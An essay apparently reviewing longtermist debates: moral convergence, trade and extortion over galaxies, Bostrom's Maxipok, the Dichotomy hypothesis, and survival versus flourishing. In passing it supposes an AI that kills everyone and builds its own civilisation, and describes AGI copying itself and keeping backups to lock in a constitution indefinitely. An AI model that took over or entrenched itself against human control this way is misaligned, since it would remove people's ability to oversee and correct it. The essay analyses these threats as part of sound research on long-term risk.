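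An optimist could reply that it's difficult to avoid the truth forever, since the dictator doesn't know in advance which thoughts would change him and may come across one by chance over millions of years. This is a reasonable hope if he is curious, but an incurious dictator can tell his advisers never to raise the subject, or to reason only from premises he likes, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook.

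Another reason for hope is the view that we perceive goodness directly in our experiences, so that anyone who had the best experiences would tend to recognise their value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this view has some merit. If it is true, even selfish people might converge on the same kind of bliss. But the dictator might want that bliss only for himself and have no interest in creating other beings to enjoy it. He might also be unable, like any human, to have the best experiences without becoming a different kind of being, in which case self-interest would give him little reason to pursue them.

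So the dictator succeeds only if he inquires openly, finds the right answer and acts on it. He could do all three, but neither knowledge nor power guarantees that he will. If each step had an even chance once he had taken the one before, *p* would be one in eight. In a discussion of *How to make the future better*, MacAskill adds that if the dictator's values turn out to be wrong, there is nobody else to trade with.

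### What people would buy with almost unlimited wealth

Economic growth might make people more altruistic even if reflection doesn't. People soon run out of useful ways to spend money on themselves, but someone who wants to help others can always help more of them. Economists represent this with a quasilinear utility function, which is the sum of a term that flattens out as people spend more on themselves and a term that rises in a straight line as they spend more on others.

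For example, suppose that someone who spends *x* dollars on herself and *y* dollars on moral aims has the utility

*U* = 100√*x* + *y*/100

She cares very little about morality at first, because her first dollars do far more for her when she spends them on herself. An extra dollar on herself adds 50/√*x*, which falls to 1/100 when *x* reaches 25 million, and she spends everything beyond that on moral aims. With 25 billion dollars, she would give away 99.9 per cent. Technology may make the people who decide the future millions of times richer than we are, so they could end up devoting nearly all resources to doing good even if their preference for it is weak.

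The argument assumes that no selfish aim is also linear. Suppose she also likes to collect galaxies, and that each dollar spent on this adds 1/50. Collecting galaxies is then always a better use of her money than moral aims, so once she has spent about 6 million dollars on comforts, she spends the rest on her collection. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that people can have unlimited desires as a group even if each person's desires are limited. For example, anyone who wants to be the richest person in the world will be satisfied on becoming the richest, but if many people want this, they will never all be satisfied. Some people will also have mistaken moral aims, and might spend their wealth on endless temples to their god.

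Current giving by billionaires doesn't provide much support for the optimists. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about 50 billion dollars a year, or 6 per cent of the 800 billion they would earn from a 5 per cent return on their wealth. The comparison is a little unfair, because billionaires reinvest most of their income and might give it away later. Their giving may be between 20 and 50 per cent of what they spend.

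Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the optimists a better reply. Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. They can fill their galaxies with simulated copies of themselves or with something they all value, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values copies of himself a thousand times as much as the shared good, and doesn't care about copies of anyone else. If they act separately, they will all make copies. But if they agree to produce the shared good, each gets a million galaxies of something he values a thousandth as much, so by his own standards he is a thousand times better off. Weak moral preferences can therefore determine how the galaxies are used, even when selfish preferences are linear in resources.

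For this to happen, power has to be widely shared. In another of the essay's examples, ten billion people have 100 trillion dollars between them. They spend 99 trillion on the shared good if they coordinate and nothing on it if they don't. A single ruler with the same preferences and all the money would spend 400 dollars on comforts and the rest on copies of himself. He might choose differently if he took his decision as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere in a vast universe would do, but that depends on a disputed theory of rational choice.

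Even when power is widely distributed, everyone would prefer that others pay for shared goods. Governments solve this problem with taxes, but Forethought thinks it would be surprisingly hard to solve with voluntary contracts, even with advanced technology. The result also depends on the form of people's preferences. For example, someone might spend the same share of her budget on shared goods even when they become cheaper.

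*p* depends most on what the shared good is. If that good produces 7 per cent as much value per unit of resources as the best use, the million owners will agree on a future worth 7 per cent of the best. Coordination could therefore greatly increase the expected value of the future and still leave *p* very low.

### Reaching the target by trade

If people don't converge, they may still be able to trade. In a case similar to one Will MacAskill describes, environmentalists want to preserve natural ecosystems and utilitarians want to spread joy as widely as possible. Suppose each group owns half of the nearby star systems and half of the distant galaxies, and sees no value in what the other does with its share. The percentages show how much of its best possible future each group gets from controlling all of a region.

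| | Nearby systems | Distant galaxies | Value before trade | Value after trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmentalists | 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Utilitarians | 1% | 99% | 50% | 99% |

In the trade, the environmentalists take all the nearby systems and the utilitarians take all the distant galaxies. Both groups reach a near-best future by their own standards without either persuading the other.

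A small minority can do well too, but only if the majority cares very little about what the minority wants. Suppose the utilitarians own a share *m* of everything, and distant galaxies account for a share *w* of what the environmentalists value. On the best terms the environmentalists would accept, the utilitarians can get *m*/*w* of the distant galaxies, or all of them if *m* is at least *w*. If *m* is 1 per cent and *w* is 10 per cent, they get a tenth of the distant galaxies. The smallest minority that Moorhouse and MacAskill consider, one person in a million, could get all of them only if *w* was no more than a millionth.

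Trade works much less well between groups that all have linear values, because they want the same galaxies. They might agree on a hybrid good, such as a society whose members are both blissful and wise, which would satisfy both hedonists and people who value wisdom. For two groups with equal resources, a perfect hybrid would double what each achieves. For a hundred groups to gain proportionally as much, they would need something nearly ideal by a hundred different standards. Groups with similar values may have less to offer each other than groups with different values. People who worship different gods both want resources for worship, and may get a better deal from an environmentalist than from each other.

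Much therefore depends on how many resources people with the right linear view control before they trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough guess is that altruists are about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in a hundred is an altruist, altruists would make up a tenth of those with linear preferences, who want as many galaxies as possible. Without a hybrid good, they would achieve only about a tenth of the value of the best future, even if they all agreed and had resources in proportion to their numbers.

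They might do better by bargaining early. People who still lack comforts may happily give up distant galaxies to get them, but once they are rich, they may want galaxies next. No good bargain would be possible if a majority banned what a minority values most, or if an early decision fixed how resources are used before anyone had worked out what to do with them.

### When threats destroy the gain

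The same differences in values that make trade possible also make extortion possible. If one group cares about animal suffering and another doesn't, the second can threaten to cause a great deal of it unless the first hands over resources, which leaves the first group worse off whether or not it gives in.

Suppose the environmentalists and utilitarians have made their trade, but somebody carries out a threat to use 1 per cent of all resources, taken from the distant galaxies, to create suffering. If suffering counts as much as joy, the future's value for the utilitarians falls from 0.99 to 0.97, because the threat removes 0.01 of joy and adds 0.01 of suffering. If suffering counts a hundred times as much, the value falls to 0.98 − 1 = −0.02, and by their standards the future is worse than extinction.

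A society might not outlaw threats, even though everyone loses something when one is carried out, because groups that expect to profit from making threats would have a reason to resist such a law. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that existing legal systems do not forbid every threat that could destroy value. People with the right moral view may also be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

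How much damage threats would do depends on the view of value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade will probably lead to a mostly-great future if value has a low ceiling and a small amount of suffering only reduces the surplus of good things. If goods and bads have separate limits, or if suffering weighs very heavily, even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could ruin the outcome. If society could prevent such threats, a mostly-great future would remain unlikely only on linear views.

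### How high *p* could be

Someone who thinks that almost anyone would eventually discover the good and act on it should put *p* close to the chance that nothing stops a society from doing so. The obstacles include an early lock-in, uncontrolled evolutionary pressures, and false ideas that spread too well to dislodge. If they are 80 per cent confident in convergence and see a 70 per cent chance of avoiding the obstacles, *p* would be 56 per cent. This position supports values of *p* from about one half upwards, even under a dictator.

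A similar range suits people whose values take few resources to satisfy, provided that power is shared and society can prevent threats. A future can be near-best by their values even if no one else shares them.

Antirealists with linear values should expect *p* to be very low, probably below 1 per cent. By their standards, a future is near-best only if people who share their exact idea of the best use of resources control nearly everything, or if a hybrid good suits everyone. Realists who think that people will learn the truth about value but not care about it should expect much the same if that truth is linear.

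Most people will be unsure which of these positions is right. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that realism is true and, if it is, a 20 per cent chance that most people will find the truth and act on it. If this person also sees a 70 per cent chance of avoiding the obstacles, and almost no chance of reaching the target if realism is false, *p* is about 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7, or 7 per cent.

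MacAskill estimates expected value rather than *p*. In his earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He has since raised his best guess to 5 to 10 per cent because of the arguments about convergence and trade. He says that the case for trade makes the figure "comfortably above 1%", at least if we set aside the risk of futures with astronomical amounts of suffering.

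If no future has negative value, *p* can't exceed the expected value divided by 0.9, because a near-best future is worth at least 0.9. The old estimate therefore implies a *p* of at most about 1 per cent, and the new one a *p* of at most about 6 to 11 per cent. Neither estimate sets a lower limit on *p*. An expected value of 7 per cent could mean that society has a 7 per cent chance of the best future and will otherwise achieve almost nothing. It could also mean that people with the right values are certain to end up with 7 per cent of the galaxies, in which case *p* is zero.

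## Whether futures are all or nothing, and the rule of minimising existential risk

A society with a 7 per cent chance of the best future has the same expected value as one that is certain to use 7 per cent of the galaxies perfectly. The first can improve its prospects only by making the best future more likely, whereas the second can try to raise its share from 7 per cent to 8. Bostrom's Maxipok, the best-known rule for improving the long-term future, suits the first case much better than the second.

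### Bostrom's rule and what would make it strict

Bostrom's rule is to make an "OK outcome" as likely as possible, and he counts an outcome as OK if it involves no existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole, so it doesn't cover how to treat friends or whether to keep a promise. He argues that an existential catastrophe would destroy so much expected value that reducing the risk should dominate every other impersonal aim.

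Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, found a gap in this reasoning. Even if existential catastrophe is the biggest problem, working on it may not be the best use of effort, because that also depends on how many people are already working on it and how much extra effort would achieve. He proposed a wider category of "trajectory changes", which are very long-lasting shifts in how the world develops. Preventing an existential catastrophe would be an extreme example, and losing a well-loved species of dolphin would be a small one. Beckstead compared such changes to the QWERTY keyboard, which happened to suit early typewriters and is now hard to replace because so many people have learned it. Values and political systems might become hard to change in the same way.

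In an e-mail reply that Beckstead published with his essay, Bostrom said that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, because the concept includes permanent lock-in to a "radically suboptimal state". He thought the concept was most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into two groups, very good and very bad, and that people need a more complicated calculation if futures vary continuously. But he thought extinction was close to all or nothing, and he mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time.

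*Beyond Existential Risk* states this as an explicit hypothesis called Dichotomy. Under this hypothesis, the difference humanity makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be close to either zero or some high value, and we can only make one of these outcomes more likely and the other less likely.

MacAskill and Assadi also state a strict version of Maxipok, under which any action that is near-best overall in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. As an illustration, they suggest thresholds of 90 per cent of the greatest possible overall benefit and 88 per cent of the greatest possible benefit from reducing existential risk. Suppose an official can fund one of two projects. The first has a benefit of 0.010, all from lower existential risk, and the second has a benefit of 0.022, of which only 0.002 comes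 from lower risk. The second project is better overall but achieves only a fifth of the possible reduction in risk. If choices like this are among the most important ones, strict Maxipok is false.

### Why a narrow target can support either answer

Futures look all or nothing on both very fussy and very easygoing views. If *v* is a millionth, an ordinary future is worth almost nothing compared with the best, and futures cluster near 0 and near 1. If *v* is 0.95, extinction is near 0 and nearly every tolerable future is near 1.

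Dichotomy is least plausible between these extremes. A target can be narrow even if the values of most likely futures are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. On the moderate lognormal distribution discussed earlier, a civilisation that spreads its resources over many uses achieves about 7 per cent of the value of the best future. Raising this to 14 per cent would double the value of the future without bringing it near the upper cluster.

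Maxipok also means different things at the two extremes, because they put common-sense utopia in different clusters. For an easygoing liberal, an OK outcome mainly requires avoiding extinction and permanent tyranny. For someone with a *v* of a millionth, a comfortable society that avoids both is still in the bad cluster. If this person puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent and *p* at 0.1, they should put the chance of an OK outcome at 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise it to 0.1, while doubling *p* would raise it to 0.16. For them, minimising existential risk mostly means steering, which is work to raise the value of the futures in which humanity survives.

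Cotton-Barratt's earlier post *Beyond Maxipok* explains why a narrow target might leave few futures of intermediate value. A civilisation has to get many decisions right to come near the best possible future, and it is extremely unlikely to do so by luck. One that does come near must have a systematically good way of making decisions, which will probably get almost everything right. On this view, there are many great futures of similar value, many worth very little by comparison, and a small chance of hellish ones. The few in between are mostly futures in which different groups share the universe.

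This is a better argument for Dichotomy than the claim that ordinary futures are poor, but it requires an extremely good process. If a future's value is the product of ten factors, a civilisation that scores 0.9 on each achieves only 0.35, a middling value. It needs about 0.99 on each to reach 0.9. A society might also reason very well about suffering while an old constitutional rule prevents it from reconsidering the size of its population. The argument works only if good judgement in some areas eventually leads to nearly perfect judgement in all of them, which is a strong form of the convergence questioned in the previous section.

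### Splitting the benefit of an action

To separate existential impact from trajectory impact, MacAskill and Assadi compare an action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which one wastes the time or money. As before, *P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. *Px* and *Kx* are their values if one does *x*, and *Pb* and *Kb* are their values on the baseline.

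If catastrophe has a value of 0, the expected value of doing *x* is *Px* × *Kx*, and the improvement on the baseline is *Px* × *Kx* − *Pb* × *Kb*. Adding and subtracting *Px* × *Kb* turns this into

(*Px* − *Pb*) × *Kb* + *Px* × (*Kx* − *Kb*)

The first term is the action's existential impact and the second is its trajectory impact.

MacAskill and Assadi apply the distinction to a case in which small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone on Earth. In this case, the chance of extinction from an attack this century is 1 per cent, and governments could reduce it to zero by forming a strong world government. But the world government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times.

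If we ignore other risks and give the future a value of 1 without the world government, *Pb* is 0.99 and *Kb* is 1. With the government, *Px* is 1 and *Kx* is 0.95. The two effects are:

- existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01;
- trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05.

The world government therefore reduces expected value from 0.99 to 0.95, although anyone who follows Maxipok should support it. Forming the government would be worthwhile only if it removed a risk of more than 5 per cent.

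The case shows how Maxipok can go wrong if Dichotomy is false, but it isn't evidence against Dichotomy, because it assumes that every surviving future becomes slightly worse. If futures were all or nothing, the government could do the same damage only by making the high cluster less likely. For example, it might lower the chance that a surviving society reaches that cluster from 50 per cent to 47.5 per cent. The chance of an OK outcome would then be 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495 without the government and 0.475 with it. If the low cluster counted as existential catastrophe, the government would have increased existential risk, so Maxipok would give the right answer.

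Dichotomy alone does not imply strict Maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi add two assumptions that they call fairly innocuous. The first is that we can meaningfully change the probability of the low cluster, and the second is that differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between the clusters. The second assumption has to be stronger than it sounds. A difference of 5 per cent may seem small beside the gap between 0 and 1, but the world government closes only a hundredth of that gap. If a philanthropist can reduce the risk of extinction by only one in a million, and survival is otherwise likely, then making surviving futures better by one part in a hundred thousand does about ten times as much good. So unless people cannot make such small improvements, the clusters must be extraordinarily tight for existential impact to be all that matters.

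The formula also gives every catastrophe the same value. An action that replaces a future full of torture with painless extinction has no existential impact, because a catastrophe occurs either way, and no trajectory impact, because trajectory impact covers only futures without a catastrophe. In his reply to Beckstead, Bostrom said that reducing the probability of outcomes with negative value was obviously important. He listed it among the effects that the simple concept of existential risk does not capture.

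### When different groups share the future

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives two general arguments against Dichotomy. The first is that groups with different aims may divide the future's resources. They might divide space roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins. If people who pursue the best use of resources get 30 per cent, and the others produce almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30 per cent as much as the best one. This is possible even if Extremity of the Best is true and the most efficient use is over a thousand times better than nearly all other likely uses. Individuals may also divide their own wealth between good causes and private projects.

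People today might be able to influence the division, for example by slightly increasing the share of people with better moral views before settlement begins. Raising this share from 30 to 31 per cent would improve the future without preventing anything that Bostrom would call drastic.

The argument is strongest on linear views. If value has a low ceiling, 30 per cent of the galaxies may be more than enough for a near-best future, unless the other groups produce a lot of suffering. *Beyond Maxipok* suggests that trade makes intermediate outcomes less likely. But trade works much less well between groups with rival linear values, and division matters most on linear views.

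A forum commenter replied that division could support Dichotomy. A lot depends on what each group wants if there are only two or three, but with a vast number the differences average out. All surviving futures would then be about equally good and the average would be hard to influence, so the most important thing would be to avoid extinction until the division happens.

To test this reply, suppose groups have equal shares. Each has an independent 10 per cent chance of using its share in the best way, and otherwise produces nothing. With one group, the future is worth 1 or 0. With two, there is an 18 per cent chance that it is worth exactly 0.5. With a million, 95 per cent of surviving futures are worth between 0.0994 and 0.1006, so futures do form two tight clusters, one at extinction and one at about 0.1.

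This example makes the target wide, because the benchmark for a best feasible future is the 99.99th percentile, which here is only about 0.101. Nearly every surviving future would be near-best, even with nine-tenths of all resources wasted.

But real groups would not be independent, because they would inherit ideas, laws and perhaps artificial advisers from the same few sources. If one source shaped them all, a million groups could succeed or fail together. More importantly, Dichotomy requires that our actions can't move the clusters, and even a tight cluster may be movable. If moral education before settlement raised each group's chance of success from 10 to 11 per cent, the upper cluster would move from 0.10 to 0.11, and almost every surviving future would be about a tenth better. The reply therefore succeeds only if nobody can affect the causes the groups share. That may be true after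 the division, but it is much less plausible beforehand.

### Averaging over uncertain theories

MacAskill and Assadi's second argument is that we don't know whether societies converge, whether value has a ceiling or how good the best uses of resources are. Someone who gives some credence to Dichotomy and some to a continuous spread of values will, overall, assign a good deal of probability to futures of intermediate value.

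Combining two theories that each make futures all or nothing can also give some futures intermediate value. In the earlier example of moral uncertainty, common-sense utopia was close in value to extinction on the linear view and to the best future on the views with a ceiling. The simple average put it about halfway between extinction and the best future, but the pairwise method put it close to extinction. Whether averaging produces intermediate values therefore depends on the exchange rate between the theories.

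MacAskill and Assadi recognise this problem. If the best futures are far better on the theories that support Dichotomy, those theories will dominate the average. They check whether this is so for each of three defences of Dichotomy:

- **Convergence.** One might think that societies would converge on the good if moral realism were true, and that less would be at stake if it were false. They reply that realism doesn't guarantee convergence. Rulers who expected moral arguments to change their minds could commit their resources to their present aims beforehand.
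- **A ceiling on value.** They consider five ways of comparing value between theories, and none makes the best future better with a reasonable ceiling than without one.
- **Extremity of the Best.** Two of the five methods do make the best futures better if this hypothesis is true. One is the variance method. The other assumes that all theories agree about the difference between two chosen outcomes, such as the actual world and the same world with one more stubbed toe.

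MacAskill and Assadi object that these two methods lead to fanaticism. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.1 that the best use is a thousand times better than most others, 0.01 that it is a hundred thousand times better, and 0.001 that it is ten billion times better. Multiplying each ratio by its credence gives 100, 1,000 and 10 million. Each less probable hypothesis adds more to the expected value of the best use than the one before, and if the series continues, that expected value has no finite limit. This is a good reason to distrust the two methods, although someone who accepts fanaticism could keep them.

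Even where averaging produces intermediate values, steering may not be the better choice. Suppose *Pb* is 0.8 and *Kb* is 0.5. One project would increase the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 1 percentage point, for a benefit of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 whether or not Dichotomy is true. Another would raise the value of surviving futures by 0.02, for a benefit of 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016, but only if Dichotomy is false. The second project is better for anyone who thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that Dichotomy is false. Someone who is 90 per cent confident in Dichotomy should choose the first, because the second has an expected benefit of only 0.1 × 0.016 = 0.0016. Uncertainty about Dichotomy is a reason not to dismiss steering in advance, but it is compatible with thinking that preventing catastrophe is usually better.

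### Whether anything short of catastrophe lasts

Maxipok could also be right if only catastrophes have lasting effects. *Beyond Maxipok* describes a "Foresight Horizon", perhaps a thousand years away or much closer, beyond which we usually can't predict the effects of our actions. Extinction is an exception, because it is permanent. If no other effects last beyond the horizon, the best we can do for the distant future is to make sure things are still going acceptably when we reach it.

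*Beyond Existential Risk* calls this view "persistence skepticism" and points out that it supports maximising the chance that *some* civilisation of human origin survives, which is a narrower rule than Maxipok. An AI that killed everyone and built its own civilisation would satisfy this rule. A persistence sceptic would therefore have to give up on aligning AI with human values as a way to improve the long-term future, although Ord makes alignment his highest priority in *The Precipice*. Someone who replies that the AI's bad values would last has accepted that values can persist, and good values might persist too.

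MacAskill and Assadi think that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, and they propose two ways it could happen. The first is through artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they think could enforce a constitution indefinitely. People change their minds and die, but a digital enforcer could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and compare itself with the original to check that its goals had not drifted. Either human rulers or the AI systems themselves could set this up.

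The second mechanism is the settlement of space. Once technology has advanced as far as it can, a group that holds a star system may be able to defend it against an attacker with far more resources. Distances are enormous, targets are hard to hit from light years away, and defenders could surround themselves with dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants. So the first groups to claim star systems might keep them forever.

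Earlier events could matter because they affect who controls these mechanisms. In MacAskill and Assadi's example, a dictator can at first hold power for only ten years. He uses that time to secure another twenty, during which AGI arrives and makes his rule permanent.

Both mechanisms are speculative. Under the second, strong defences would settle who owns a star system, but the owners could still change their minds about what to do with it. Fixing their values too would require something like the first mechanism. A forum commenter doubts that AGI could provide this, because it would keep learning about the world, and new evidence could change how it pursued its goals or even what its concepts meant. The commenter adds that rational agents sometimes act at random, which would give a locked-in society occasional chances to escape.

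Over such long periods, even a small chance of collapse matters. Suppose the world government in the earlier case had a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing each century. It would last 100 million years on average, or about a tenth of a billion-year future. If value were spread evenly over that future and civilisation recovered fully after the collapse, a 5 per cent loss while the government lasted would reduce total value by about 0.5 per cent. Since removing the risk of extinction is worth 1 per cent, forming the government would now be the better choice. The original conclusion holds only if the damage lasts for more than a fifth of the future. The damage could outlast the government if, for example, the government had already decided who would own the galaxies.

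### What it takes to replace a rule of thumb

Cotton-Barratt objects that a rule of thumb can't be true or false. It will sometimes give the wrong answer, and we should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people could have adopted. But it can be false that nearly everyone who wants to do the most good impartially should follow Maxipok, and he takes that claim to be Forethought's real target. He credits the full article with saying openly that it replaces Bostrom's original with a precise principle, but doubts he would have accepted that principle even when he broadly supported Maxipok.

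He also thinks this strong principle needs an implausibly strong form of Dichotomy, which he guesses Bostrom would not have endorsed. Bostrom's reply to Beckstead supports the guess, because he allowed there that global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously and might affect the long-term outcome just as continuously. Cotton-Barratt's weaker version, in which most harmful lock-ins leave less than a tenth of the value, permits exceptions but could still guide many decisions.

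The more practical part of Cotton-Barratt's objection is that strict Maxipok is false if any better action exists, but people can only improve on the rule if they can find that action. Similarly, always taking the motorway is a good rule for a driver who can't tell in advance which side roads are faster, even though the driver will sometimes miss a faster one.

*Beyond Existential Risk* offers an alternative, which is to avoid bad lock-ins and improve any that occur. It recommends attention to "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Some of its suggestions are concrete, such as requiring countries to reauthorise major treaties periodically and temporarily banning claims to resources in space. But Cotton-Barratt is right that the article does not show that people pursuing these aims would do better than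 people trying to follow Maxipok. The 0.1 per cent threshold measures how much is at stake in an event, and is a poor guide to how much anyone can do about it. Beckstead found the same gap in Bostrom's argument.

Beckstead also acknowledges that many trajectory changes are unpredictable. Nobody could have foreseen the lasting effects of the life of Jesus. The importance of the United States Constitution was easier to see when it was written, but it would still have been hard to predict which measures would turn out best.

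Maxipok may also be easier to cooperate on. One commenter suggests that rival powers such as the United States and China could agree not to end the world much more easily than they could agree on which values to make permanent. A reader of Forethought's summary objects that Maxipok assumes we know how to reduce existential risk. People who share that aim still disagree about whether to slow AI development or press on in the hope of solving alignment before less careful developers build something dangerous.

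*Beyond Maxipok* keeps the rule and adds a second target, "good reflective governance". This is a state in which society reasons well enough, and starts from good enough values, to eventually reach a great future. Cotton-Barratt thinks we don't yet understand what this requires, and fears that trying to establish it soon could leave out something essential. A dictatorship might reflect carefully forever and still miss what is valuable. For now he would encourage truth-seeking, cooperation and research into what good reflection involves.

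He recommends this even though he thinks futures are nearly all or nothing, so one can look beyond survival without rejecting Dichotomy. His second target adds to Maxipok because he does not count merely "fine" futures as existential catastrophes.

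## Choosing between survival and steering

Work on Cotton-Barratt's two targets draws on the same people and money, so anyone who accepts both has to decide how much effort each deserves. MacAskill frames this choice by expressing the expected value of the future as Surviving (the chance that we avoid a near-worthless future this century) times Flourishing (the future's expected value if we do).

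For illustration, he puts Surviving at 80 per cent and Flourishing at 10 per cent, figures he says are close to his own views. Their product is 0.08. Certain survival would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Perfect flourishing would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to the series, by MacAskill and Trammell, sets out the assumptions behind the formula. To have a long future, humanity must survive this century and later ones. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody today can change the odds of surviving the later centuries. Those odds then scale the value of every option by the same amount, so we can ignore them when comparing options. MacAskill and Trammell also assume that Flourishing is positive, since otherwise survival would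 not be worth aiming for.

The figure of 36 depends heavily on the inputs. If Surviving is 65 per cent and Flourishing is 50 per cent, perfect flourishing adds only 1.9 times as much as perfect survival. If they are 99 per cent and 1 per cent, it adds 9,801 times as much. MacAskill and Trammell favour a ratio of around 100. In a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill noted that if Flourishing is 10 per cent, it has more room for improvement than Surviving as long as existential risk this century is below 90 per cent. He conceded that the argument weakens a lot as the risk rises.

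### Room for improvement and what effort can buy

Even if completely solving one problem would be 36 times as valuable as completely solving another, the second is the better one to work on if the same effort would solve more than 36 times as large a share of it.

The ratio also depends on how we measure progress. The ratio of 36 comes from closing the same fraction of each shortfall, but Flourishing is 90 points short and Surviving is 20 points short. Closing a hundredth of each gap therefore means raising Flourishing by 0.9 points and Surviving by 0.2, and the larger increase may well be harder to achieve. If we instead compare equal increases of one percentage point, raising Flourishing adds 0.008 and raising Surviving adds 0.001, a ratio of 8.

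MacAskill and Trammell estimate the value of extra effort on each problem from its scale, how neglected it is and how easy it is to make progress on. They guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as Surviving. Most people do not want to die, so they will probably spend more on preventing catastrophes as the dangers become obvious, but hardly anyone would pay to ensure that distant galaxies are put to their best use. US government agencies value a statistical life at about 10 million dollars. At that rate, Americans would pay over a trillion dollars to avoid a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that killed them all.

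The trillion-dollar figure is doubtful. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Christopher Clay pointed out that governments spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease. Toby Tremlett, the host, added that officials designed the figure for much smaller trade-offs. But the comparison depends only on the weaker claim, which is hard to deny, that people care more about staying alive than about how galaxies are used.

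MacAskill and Trammell then guess that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable, which roughly cancels its neglectedness. Taken literally, these estimates would make steering about 100 times better than work on survival because of its greater scale, but MacAskill and Trammell conclude only that the two are roughly comparable. This caution is reasonable, since the ranges for neglectedness and tractability could combine to favour either side by a factor of ten, and nobody has measured tractability. MacAskill calls low tractability the strongest argument against his view and the reason he is not confident that steering comes first.

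There are several reasons to be pessimistic about steering. A company or a single country can stockpile protective equipment or fund alignment research, but rules about AI rights or the ownership of space need many governments to agree. People may resist rules that work against their interests, as owners of digital workers probably would. Some of the issues will arise only after AI has advanced a long way, when AI systems can do much of the thinking and early human work may prove irrelevant. MacAskill and Trammell add that steering may take years to produce results, so it looks better if artificial general intelligence is at least three years away.

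But they also argue that tractability varies less than people expect. Suppose each doubling of resources solves another 10 per cent of a typical problem. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to make the same progress. A problem ten times more tractable would be completely solved by a single doubling, and few large, neglected problems can be that easy. So most problems that effort can help solve should differ in tractability by no more than a factor of about a hundred. This is a helpful check on extreme estimates, but it assumes that effort can improve steering at all, and it leaves out the possibility that well-meant work makes the future worse.

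They put more weight on experience. Ten years ago, work on AI takeover and engineered pandemics seemed hopelessly speculative, and they were sceptical of it themselves, but dozens of organisations now do it. They hope steering will follow the same path by starting with present-day versions of later problems, such as which values to give current AI systems or who may mine asteroids. The precedent is encouraging for building a field, but it is stronger evidence that these causes can absorb people and money than that the risks have fallen. One voter in the Forum's debate on the question asked for a harder test, which is to find work from twenty years ago that aimed specifically at the distant future and still matters today.

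### Two actions compared

The value of ordinary futures also affects the choice. Suppose the probability of survival is 80 per cent, and a surviving society has a 10 per cent chance (*p*) of a near-best future, whose value we again round up to 1. With the same money, a foundation can take action A, which raises the probability of survival by one percentage point, or action B, which raises *p* by two percentage points.

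A adds 0.01 × (*p* + (1 − *p*)*v*), because each extra surviving world may turn out near-best or ordinary. B adds 0.8 × 0.02 × (1 − *v*), because it helps only if we survive, and then it replaces an ordinary future with a near-best one. The last column of the table shows how much the foundation would have to raise *p* to do as much good as A.

| Value of an ordinary future (*v*) | Gain from A | Gain from B | Rise in *p* that would match A |
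|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0011 | 0.0158 | 0.14 points |
| 0.3 | 0.0037 | 0.0112 | 0.66 points |
| 0.6 | 0.0064 | 0.0064 | 2 points |
| 0.8 | 0.0082 | 0.0032 | 5.1 points |

B is over 14 times as good as A for someone with a fussy view, but A is more than twice as good as B for an easygoing liberal with a *v* of 0.8. The two agree about every probability and about what each action would achieve, but the first should fund B and the second should fund A.

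In Tremlett's symposium, Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that improvements to values and institutions may not last without lock-in. MacAskill thought lock-in this century quite a bit more likely than extinction, while Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely. At the fussy end, with a *v* of 0.01, B's expected gain would be 0.0016 even if its effect had only a one-in-ten chance of lasting, which is still more than A's. With a *v* of 0.8, B's expected gain is smaller than A's even if its effect is certain to last.

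*The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* uses similar figures, with a 10 per cent risk of extinction, a *p* of 0.1 and a *v* of 0.01. On those numbers, eliminating the risk of extinction would do only as much good as raising *p* from 10 to 11.2 per cent.

A smaller *p* does not in itself make steering more valuable. When *v* is close to zero, the expected value of the future is almost exactly the probability of survival multiplied by *p*, so an action's value depends on the proportion by which it raises either one. A raises survival by an eightieth of its present level, and B raises *p* by a fifth. If *p* were one in a thousand and the foundation could again raise it by a fifth, B would still be 16 times as good as A, but both would achieve a hundredth as much as before. The ratio of room for improvement, however, would rise from 36 to about 4,000. The enormous ratios that come from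 a very low *p* are therefore of little use in deciding where to work, unless a very low *p* is also easier to raise by a given proportion.

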